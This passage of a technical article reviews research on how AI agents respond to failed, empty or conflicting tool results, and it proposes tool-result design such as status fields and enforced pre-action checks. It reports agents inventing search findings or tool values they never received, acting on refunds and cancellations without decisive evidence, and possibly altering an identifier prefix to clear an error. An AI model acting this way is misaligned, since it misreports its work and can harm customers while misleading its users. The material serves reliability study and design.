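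### Correct answers without evidence

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. With the explained refusal, their average abstention rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered 39% of the unanswerable questions correctly and 43% wrongly, and about 14% of their runs ended without an answer.

It is debatable whether this counts as failure. The normal prompt told agents to use the search tool and to answer "unknown" if they couldn't answer, but a model that remembers the answer can give it. If abstaining does neither good nor harm, then at these rates answering is better on average only when a wrong answer does less than 39/43 (about 0.9) times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Answering from memory may be acceptable in a quiz but not in accounting. The experiment also covered only public facts, and a model can't remember last week's entries in a private ledger.

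The system prompt instruction is a clearer test of obedience because it told agents not to guess without evidence. It raised the two models' abstention rate to 17.3%, but they still answered about two thirds of the questions. For Opus 5.5, the extra abstentions mostly replaced correct answers. Its abstention rate rose by about 20 percentage points, while its correct answers fell by about 16 points and its wrong ones by only 4. A user who wants every answer to rest on evidence might still welcome this change. The experimenters combined the instruction with a refusal only for the Qwen models, so we don't know whether the combination would work better for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

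Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, abstained on fewer than 1% of questions when it received the explained refusal. Its training had rewarded exact answers and never "unknown". It searched more often before answering, and in 72% of its wrong runs its reasoning described a finding that the tool had not returned. After four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" that Laertes's father is Polonius. This is true in *Hamlet*, but no search had returned it.

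### Detecting a failed search

In these tests the tool always refused at the right time. A real search tool would have to detect its own failures, and the detectors the experimenters tried were much less reliable. These results are for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA.

| Detector | Unanswerable questions with a refusal | Answerable questions with a refusal | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
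| None | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Classifier that uses the search engine's ranking scores | 37% | 7% | 26% |
| Model that scores each passage against the query | 39% | 6% | 32% |
| The same model, set to refuse more readily | 61% | 11% | 45% |
| Language model judge, which also removes passages it rejects | 71% | 34% | 57% |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Abstention rose with the share of failures that the detector caught, so better detectors would improve results for an agent that obeys refusals. Even a low rate of false refusals can matter, though, because most questions are usually answerable. If 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, the passage-scoring model at its stricter setting would refuse on about 39 of those and on 54 of the 900 answerable ones. The language model judge refused at least once on 52% of Haiku's answerable HotpotQA questions, and Haiku's accuracy on those questions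 fell from 54% to 45%.

### Failed tools and conflicting results

*Search Engines Never Say No* cites work by Sethi and colleagues in which an explicit error flag stopped agents from inventing values after an API tool had failed. This flag is closest to the perfect detector in the refusal experiment, because an API call that ends in an error is known to have failed, whereas a search tool can only estimate whether its results are useless.

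It also cites work by Xu and Wu in which the wording of error messages affected how well agents recovered. Recovery is a different goal from abstention, and wording may affect the strongest models differently in the two cases. According to the title of their paper, error messages written for developers "hurt the most capable agents most", but in the refusal experiment, wording made little difference to Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

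Agents handle a failed tool better than two results that disagree. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 263 pairs of tasks in simulated services. The tasks in a pair differ in one detail, so the agent should complete one and either refuse the other or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it gets both right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero.

Across 17 models, agents passed an average of 56% of the pairs in which an essential tool failed and 28% of those in which the evidence conflicted. In one conflict task, the agent had to verify a file's version before writing a briefing, but the file's metadata gave 2024 and a registry listed 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly declined 96% of the failed-tool tasks but only 53% of the conflict tasks, counting only tasks whose counterpart it had completed. One likely reason is that a failed tool returns an obvious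 error, whereas an agent can find a conflict only by comparing two results that each look normal.

Even so, missing information doesn't explain most of the failures that Liu and colleagues observed. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task, a tool had already returned that reason to the agent. Sometimes the agent reacted too late, as when seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

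Skill at completing tasks also did not predict skill at declining them. On average, models completed 81% of the tasks they should have done and declined 59% of those they should have declined. Gemini 3 Flash completed 92% and correctly declined 44%, while Opus 4.7 completed 77% and correctly declined 79%. Each model attempted each task only once. The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

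### Recognising useless results without stopping

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether agents recognise useless evidence and whether they act on that judgment. Their failing search tool returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. They asked the models to judge each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so that being asked couldn't influence the agent's behaviour. The models called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they had used all eight permitted actions.

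Agents in this experiment were meant to stop searching and answer, from memory if necessary, because the scoring counted an unanswered question as wrong. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless, but it answered only one of those questions unprompted. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 (40%) right. In the refusal experiment, the preferred response to the same lack of evidence was "unknown". A message that the search failed doesn't specify which response the task calls for, so the developer has to decide.

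Adding information to the prompt changed when the agents stopped, but mostly not why. When allowed to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B often answered before it had seen any real result. It did this on 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. When told how many steps they had, the smaller models tended to wait until the last one to stop. Models only partly followed a written rule to stop after five useless results, and showing them a running count didn't make them use it to decide when to stop.

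The rule worked reliably when the harness enforced it by removing every option except answering. With this rule, Haiku's average success rate rose from 50% to 60% across six conditions, which ranged from a working tool to one that always failed. Without any prompting, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence.

### Acting without the decisive record

Acting without evidence can do more damage than answering without it. In *From Evidence to Action*, before refunding a duplicate charge, an agent must establish that the charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and how much it was. When the experimenters withheld a decisive record from 43 tasks, agents still acted in roughly half of the runs.

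The agents generally looked for evidence. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they called the tool that should have supplied the record, though not necessarily for that exact record or before acting. The experimenters then tried different messages while keeping the record unavailable. The table shows in how many of the 43 cases each agent acted.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
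|---|---|---|---|
| Record unavailable | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Plus a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Plus the relevant tool responses, already collected | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| Plus a claim by the requester that the record was checked and satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The explicit warning had no clear effect. An experiment of this size could miss a small benefit, but probably not one as large as the requester's claim produced. The claim was reassuring, so its large reduction in action is surprising. The claim may have drawn the agent's attention to a specific record it couldn't find, while the warning was general. Models may also have learned to distrust such assurances. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

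In a separate test on 22 of the cases, the experimenters changed a record so that it contradicted the action. This reduced how often agents acted by 55 to 70 percentage points, compared with 37 to 45 for a missing record. The larger reduction may not be general, because DeepSeek and GLM acted about equally often in both conditions when they ran in a different harness.

The experiments on missing records didn't include Claude or GPT models, but these models also acted too early in the paper's main benchmark. In single-action runs where the model acted, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code acted before completing the required investigation 39% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex did so 46% of the time. When they completed the investigation before acting, they succeeded 100% and 97% of the time, respectively.

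Agents did much better when someone else gathered the evidence. DeepSeek in one harness and GLM in two judged 95% to 99% of proposed actions correctly when they were given all the evidence, but completed only 28% to 52% of the same tasks on their own. Much of this gap is probably because agents working on their own also had to work out the action. In another comparison, where the experimenters proposed the action in both conditions, the gap was usually 5 to 13 points.

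### Skipping a tool, ignoring it or inventing a result

Better messages from a tool can't help an agent that never calls it. *ToolFailBench* measures failure to call a tool separately from failures that occur after a call. The table shows, in percentages, how five of the 19 models responded to the benchmark's 750 trap questions, where the tool contradicts what the model probably remembers.

| Model | Used the result correctly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
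|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 |

Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of correct use, at 86.33%. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped the tool more often than it ignored the tool's result. Calling tools more readily isn't enough to fix this, because models can also call them unnecessarily. In another 250 tasks that needed no tool, Llama-3.1-70B called one 78% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B never did.

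The last column may understate how often agents invent results, because it counts only details added after a real call. Two small models that the ranking leaves out, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid tool calls on these tasks, but some of their answers still cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. The benchmark counts such answers as skipping the tool, although they look like results to a user.

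In *ToolFailBench*, 17 of the 19 models ignored the tool's result in less than 6% of tasks, so most models readily accept a value that contradicts their memory. In the refusal experiment, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 relied on memory when the tool gave them no value. The two findings are compatible, but the Claude models in *ToolFailBench* were all older, so its results don't show whether Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 would also accept a contradictory value.

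### Proving that something did not happen

When an agent reports that no record exists, it is making a claim about every place the record could be. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) tests whether an agent has searched widely enough to make such a claim. One part of the test has 39 questions about whether something happened in a simulated company. For each question, the test lists the places the agent has to check. The answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%.

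One question was whether anyone had created a page involving an employee called Jamie on 2 March 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that nobody had. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. It scored 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search, which gives

0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

Flynt also gave the question and the agent's response to two other language models, which rated the response 0.9 and 0.85. They had neither the correct answer nor a log of the agent's searches, so they could judge only whether the response sounded plausible.

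DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average answer score across the 39 questions was 0.359 with search tools and 0.487 without them. The score without tools is close to chance, so the searches may have made its answers worse, which could happen if the agent treated a search of a few places as proof that nothing existed. But the difference is only about five questions and could be due to chance.

The test can measure coverage because its configuration specifies where the evidence should be. In a real company, someone would first have to list every place where a record might be, and if they left one out, a search that missed it would still look complete.

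## Designing tool results that carry their context

The search tool that returned invoice 4471 could have supplied all six of the facts that its record left out. Most of them are the same for every invoice in a result, so the tool can state them once, above the list. A rebuilt result, shown here with only the first of its 20 invoices, might look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "resolved",
  "query_applied": {"payment_status": "unpaid", "age_days_over": 90},
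  "returned": 20,
  "total": 312,
  "next_cursor": "p2",
  "currency": "USD",
  "read_at": "2026-10-05T10:00:00Z",
  "source": "billing ledger",
  "environment": "live",
  "invoices": [
    {"id": 4471, "amount_cents": 1200, "age_days": 93}
  ]
}
```

Each new field separates two situations in which the agent should act differently.

| Field | The two situations |
|---|---|
| `status` | The search worked, or it failed. |
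| `query_applied` | The server returned only unpaid invoices, or it ignored that filter and returned every old one. |
| `returned`, `total` | These 20 invoices are all the matches, or there are 292 more. |
| `next_cursor` | The agent can request the next page, or it has to narrow its search to see the rest. |
| `currency`, `amount_cents` | The customer owes $12, or $1,200. |
| `age_days` | The invoice is 93 days old and past the limit, or 93 hours old. |
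| `read_at` | The tool read the ledger a minute ago, or before the customer's latest payment. |
| `source` | The record comes from the ledger, or from a spreadsheet that a colleague once exported. |
| `environment` | Cancelling affects a real customer, or an invented one. |

These fields are useful only if their values come from the system that produced the result. The server should fill in `query_applied` from the query it ran. If the wrapper copies the agent's request into that field instead, the field will read "unpaid" even when the server has dropped the filter. The system that answered should also supply `environment`, because a harness that sends requests to the wrong system will label the results wrongly too. If a wrapper can't determine a value, it should return "unknown" rather than guess.

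Some servers can't count all the matches quickly. They can still return a yes-or-no field for whether more exist, so the agent knows when its list is incomplete.

### What the extra fields cost

With spaces removed, the text around the list adds 238 characters to a bare list. The longer names `amount_cents` and `age_days` add 11 characters per invoice. A result with 20 invoices grows from 701 characters to 1,159, or roughly 115 to 150 extra tokens.

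The tool states the shared fields once because repeating them for all 20 invoices would take up 4,500 characters. It keeps the units in field names such as `amount_cents` because a program or a summary may separate an invoice from the header. This takes 220 characters, compared with about 40 for stating the units once. If the list mixes currencies, each invoice also needs its own currency field.

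These fields add proportionally less to longer results. They make a single invoice nearly eight times as long, a list of 20 invoices 65% longer and a list of 200 about 35% longer. Adding 150 tokens and keeping them in the history for 100 more calls costs about 0.4 cents at the prices for Claude Opus 5.5 given earlier. The refund error described earlier was an overpayment of $1,188, so the fields would recover their cost if they prevented one such error in every 290,000 results.

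Extra text may also distract the model. Kate and colleagues raised accuracy by removing irrelevant material from tool results, but they removed about 56,000 characters on average, more than a hundred times what these fields add. Nobody appears to have measured whether a few hundred characters of context do any harm. The risk is greater when an agent has dozens of tools and each adds fields that no decision depends on. A toolmaker can reasonably leave out a field if changing its value would never change what the agent should do.

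Facts that never change can go in the tool's description, which the model reads before it calls the tool. The Model Context Protocol recommends this for expiry rules, such as a shopping basket expiring after 24 hours of inactivity. If the agent calls the tool often, a description uses fewer tokens than a header, but it puts the fact farther from the value it helps interpret.

### What the Model Context Protocol provides

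Many toolmakers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so they don't design the whole format themselves. The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and the maintainers announced on the project's blog, *Posts*, that they plan to release the next one on 30 March 2027. The specification uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Feature | Rule | What remains optional |
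|---|---|---|
| Output schema | If a tool has one, the server must return data that fits it, and the client should check. | A tool doesn't need one. |
| Structured content | A server that returns JSON data in this field should also return it as text. | The field is optional unless the tool has an output schema. |
| Error flag | Clients should show the model any error that occurs while a tool runs, such as an invalid date. | Clients may withhold errors in the request itself, such as an unknown tool name. |
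| Annotations | None | A server can mark content with its intended audience, its importance and the time it last changed. |
| Resource links | None | A tool can return the address of a larger document, which the client can then fetch. |

The error flag is off unless the server turns it on, according to *mcp_types*, the reference for the Model Context Protocol's Python library. A server that silently drops a filter detects no error, so it leaves the flag off.

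MCP defines the container for a tool result and leaves most of the contents to the toolmaker. It has no standard field for a unit, or for whether a system is live. It has a next-page cursor for lists of tools and resources and a total for auto-completion suggestions, but it defines neither for tool results.

Some of its features come close to what the invoice agent needs. The `lastModified` annotation gives the time when the material last changed, not when the tool read it. A server can also state how long a client may reuse the contents of a resource, but the Python library has no such field for tool results. Servers should identify themselves on every result, but that label is not a reliable record of the source. The library's documentation restricts it to display, logging and debugging because nobody verifies it.

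Another set of hints describes the tool rather than its results, such as whether it only reads data. Clients must not trust these hints unless they trust the server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol's list of open questions still includes whether to add annotations for tool responses.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), a server must return an error, not an empty list, when a resource doesn't exist, because an empty list could also mean that the resource exists but has no content. The protocol has no equivalent rule for a search tool that finds nothing.

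### What the client passes to the model

A toolmaker who fills in every field may still not know which ones the model will read. MCP lets a server return the same data as text and as structured content, but doesn't specify which version the client should forward to the model. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey from June 2026, examined the source code of 19 open-source clients.

| What the model receives when both are present | Clients | Facts that get lost |
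|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10 | Those stated only in the structured content |
| Structured content only | 4 | Those stated only in the text |
| Both | 5 | None, but the data usually appears twice |

The first group includes Cline and Zed, and the second includes OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's VS Code. The survey left out closed-source clients, whose code outsiders can't check.

Users of two closed products have reported opposite behaviour. In *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, a Cursor user found that a result with only structured content never reached the model. In *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response*, a developer building a ChatGPT app found that the model seemed to use only the structured content. The Cursor user also reported that the model saw the tool definition without its output schema. If so, a model in Cursor that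 called MCP's example weather tool would receive 22.5 without the word "Celsius", which appears only in that schema. Someone proposed clarifying the specification, but the maintainers deferred the proposal in May 2026.

One of the examples in the Model Context Protocol specification would lose information in a text-only client. A tool that lists users returns each person's identifier, name and email address as structured content, but its text version reads "Found 2 users" and gives only the names and email addresses. An agent that then had to remove one of the users wouldn't have the identifier. The protocol's design document for this feature requires servers that return a list this way to include the complete JSON as text if they want to support older clients, but the example doesn't include it.

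GitLab's command-line tool had the reverse problem. According to the bug report *MCP server*, its server put the output in the text and only page information in the structured content. A client that prefers structured content would have given the model the page information without the output.

The safest choice for now is to put the same complete record in both places, even though some models will read it twice. Toolmakers should also be careful with the audience annotation, because a client can use it to filter content. If a server marks a warning as meant for the user, the model may never see it.

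### A valid result that still misleads

Checking a result against its output schema catches missing fields and wrong types, but not a wrong interpretation. Suppose the billing tool's schema contains this entry:

`"amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount in cents"}`

The tool returns 1200, and the client confirms that 1200 is a number. If the client doesn't show the schema to the model, the model may still read the amount as $1,200.

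The schema can also go out of date. Suppose a developer changes the server to return dollars but forgets to update the description. The same invoice now has an amount of 12, which is also a valid number. A model that reads the description carefully will conclude that the customer owes 12 cents.

The toolmaker can add a required `unit` field whose only permitted value is "cents", so that a result labeled "dollars" would fail the check. A server that changed the numbers but kept the label would still pass, because the check doesn't compare the label with the amount. To catch that error, the developer can fetch an invoice with a known amount after every change to the server and confirm that the result matches.

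### Found, not found and not checked

The agent should look for a payment before it cancels invoice 4471. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) sets out a method for specifying what agents may do, in which every required piece of evidence has one of four statuses.

| Status | Result of the payment search | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The customer paid on 2 October. | Leave the invoice alone. |
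| Empty match | The search worked and found no payment. | Cancel, but only if this source would contain any payment the customer had made. |
| Lookup error | The payment service didn't answer. | Don't cancel, and report that the payment check failed. |
| Stale | The payment data is from last night. | Search again, or report that the data is too old. |

The method's central rule is that a program must never turn a failed lookup or an empty match into a default value such as zero or false. The mistake is easy to make. In JavaScript, for example, `paid ?? 0` means "use the amount paid, or zero if there is no value". If the payment service is down, the program reports that the customer has paid nothing, and an agent reading that report has no reason to doubt it.

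Under the method, if a required item isn't resolved, the agent has to name the missing item and either abstain or pass the decision to a person. Whether an empty match proves that something doesn't exist depends on what the source covers. If the company enters cheques by hand a week after they arrive, an empty match doesn't show that a customer hasn't paid. People who know the data have to settle such questions in advance. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends examining real records to see how each source represents a true zero, an empty field, a missing row and a failed read. It also recommends asking the data's owner what each column means instead of guessing from its name.

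The method has had little testing. The only example that was run is a small program that divides electricity demand between two data centres, and it doesn't use a language model. In one case, the demand is 600 kilowatts, the second site has 400 kilowatts to spare, and the record for the first site is missing. The ordinary version of the program treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version that follows the rule reports insufficient evidence and names the site whose record is missing. In another case, the first site does have zero capacity, and both versions correctly report the shortage.

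These cases show that ordinary code can preserve the distinction, but not that an agent will respect it. The paper's other example, about moderating product reviews, uses invented numbers. The paper calls a controlled study with a named model the most important next step. Until someone runs that study, the best evidence comes from the experiments on refusals and failed tools described earlier, in which some models changed their behaviour a lot and others hardly at all.

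The status can also get lost after the agent handles it correctly. According to the paper, an interface may display a finding of insufficient evidence as a green "Confirmed" card.

### Empty, oversized and late results

Some tools return plain text with no room for a status field, so the harness has to supply one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues 30 decisions a harness builder has to make, one of which covers tools that return nothing, return too much or take too long.

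When a command produces no output, Joshi recommends replacing the blank with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)", so that the model doesn't mistake success for failure. Three clients in the survey above, Cline, LibreChat and Roo-Code, instead turn empty text into "(No response)", which sounds like a failure. They also read only the text, so if a server put its whole answer in the structured content, the model would probably think the server hadn't responded. Joshi's wording is too vague for a search, where the agent needs to know that the tool looked for matches and found none.

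Joshi's rule for oversized output is to give the model a limited amount and keep the full version available, for instance in a file. If the tool writes its header before its list, as in the rebuilt invoice result, even a short preview will include the total and the units. A harness that removes whole rows to save space should also reduce the `returned` count to match the rows that are left.

When an agent rereads a file that hasn't changed, the harness can return the word "unchanged" to save tokens. This works only while the earlier copy is still in the context window. If the harness has since replaced that copy with a summary, "unchanged" refers to text that the agent can no longer read.

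Late results can do the most damage. A "timed out" message might mean that the harness stopped the command, or only that it stopped waiting. If a refund command is still running, an agent that tries again may refund the customer twice. Joshi therefore requires the harness either to kill the command and report that it did, or to move it to the background and report when it ends. Joshi's own harness broke this rule in one mode, where it reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running and completed its work.

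The catalogue's evidence comes mostly from that one harness, which Joshi built and assessed alone, largely with scripted replies in place of a real model. Of the 30 items on the checklist, 11 held, 14 failed and Joshi didn't test the other five. Joshi doesn't claim that following the rules improves an agent's answers.

### Short results and readable identifiers

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* seems to conflict with this approach because it favours short results. It suggests giving a tool a parameter that lets the agent choose a concise or detailed response. In the earlier Slack example, the concise response leaves out the message identifiers.

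The concise version of a tool result can fairly safely leave out an identifier, because an agent that needs it can't make its next call without it and will have to ask for the detailed version. If a unit is missing, the agent can carry on without noticing. The concise version should therefore keep facts the agent wouldn't notice were missing and drop those it would have to ask for before continuing. For invoices, that means keeping the currency, the total and the environment, and dropping things like the address of the PDF.

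Anthropic also advises toolmakers to replace long random identifiers with meaningful names, or even with simple numbers starting from zero. It reports, without giving figures, that this made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks because the model invented fewer identifiers. The Model Context Protocol instead recommends opaque identifiers for things a server keeps between calls, such as shopping baskets, because a visible structure encourages guessing.

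A tool can often satisfy both concerns by returning a name for the model to read and an opaque identifier for it to copy. The name can't serve as the identifier because two customers may share it. Simple numbers are also risky because the same number can exist in both the live ledger and the test copy. A prefix, as in `test_4471`, would let the live cancellation tool reject an identifier from the test copy. But a model might change the prefix to make the error go away, so the rest of the identifier should also differ between the two systems.

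### Fields, code and enforced checks

A model may not use a fact even when it is clearly labelled. In Jeffries's archive experiments, most identifier errors remained despite better wording, and warnings had weak effects in several of the other experiments described earlier. Two stronger options for toolmakers are to let a program process the result or to have software check the action.

Programs work well for exact comparisons across many records. To find every unpaid invoice over 90 days old among 312, the agent can write a loop that fetches each page and tests `age_days > 90`, without reading the rows itself. The program still needs the right units, and its output is a new tool result that can also lose context. If it prints only "47", the output doesn't show whether that is the number of invoices, the number on the last page or an amount of money. The program should print the number with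 the filter it used and how many records it examined.

A check before the action works even if the model has misread something. Suppose the cancellation tool requires the agent to restate what it believes about the invoice:

`cancel_invoice(id=4471, expected_status="unpaid", expected_amount_cents=1200)`

The server compares these values with the ledger when cancelling and refuses if either differs. This catches a payment that arrived after the search, as well as an agent that has read the amount as dollars and converted it to 120,000 cents. If the agent took number 4471 from the test copy, the amounts will probably not match.

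The check will block a legitimate cancellation if a late fee has changed the amount, so the error message should include the current values. It also can't detect that the agent has misunderstood the request. If the user wanted to spare one customer's invoices, the agent could still cancel them with every value matching.

A tool can ask a person for input before it completes an action. The current version of MCP supports this by letting a server answer a call with a request for further input. A billing server, for example, could ask for confirmation whenever a cancellation exceeds $500. People who get too many of these requests may start approving them without reading, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions that are costly and hard to reverse.

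Software should enforce a rule when developers can specify it exactly and breaking it would have serious consequences. The agent still needs labelled fields for decisions that take judgment, such as whether a customer's note is a good reason to wait.

### Changing one fact at a time

A toolmaker can find out whether a field does its job by changing one contextual fact, keeping the value the same and watching what the agent does. For the age of an invoice, the test has these steps:

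1. Write two results that are identical except for one fact. Both contain the number 93, but one gives it in days and the other in hours.
2. Decide on the right action for each before running the agent. It should cancel the invoice at 93 days and leave it alone at 93 hours.
3. Send both results through the real harness and save the text that reaches the model.
4. Run the agent many times on each and count how often it cancels.
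5. Repeat the test with a pair that differs only in something irrelevant, such as the customer's name. The agent should act the same way in both.

The third step is the most important. If the two saved texts are the same, the tool or the harness has lost the fact, so changing the prompt or buying a better model can't make the test pass.

If the texts differ, let *a* be the share of runs in which the agent cancels at 93 days and *b* the share in which it cancels at 93 hours. The difference *a* − *b* is 1 for an agent that always uses the unit correctly and 0 for one that ignores it. Suppose an agent cancels in 95% of runs in both cases, so the difference is 0. A developer who tried only the version with days would see 95% correct answers and wrongly conclude that the agent understood the field.

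Small tests can rule out only high error rates. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, an agent that makes no mistakes in 20 runs of one version could still have a true error rate as high as about 15%.

The same procedure works for the other fields. The agent should report that it has finished if the total is 20 and fetch the next page if it is 312. The status of a payment search can be an empty match or a lookup error, much as the two electricity cases differed only in whether the first site's capacity was zero or unknown. For `read_at`, the developer has to choose times that are clearly fresh and clearly stale, because people disagree about the cases in between.

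When a fact reaches the model but doesn't change its behaviour, an enforced check usually works better than a more emphatic label. The developer should also repeat the test in every client that will use the tool, since a unit that reaches the model in Codex may never reach it in Cline.
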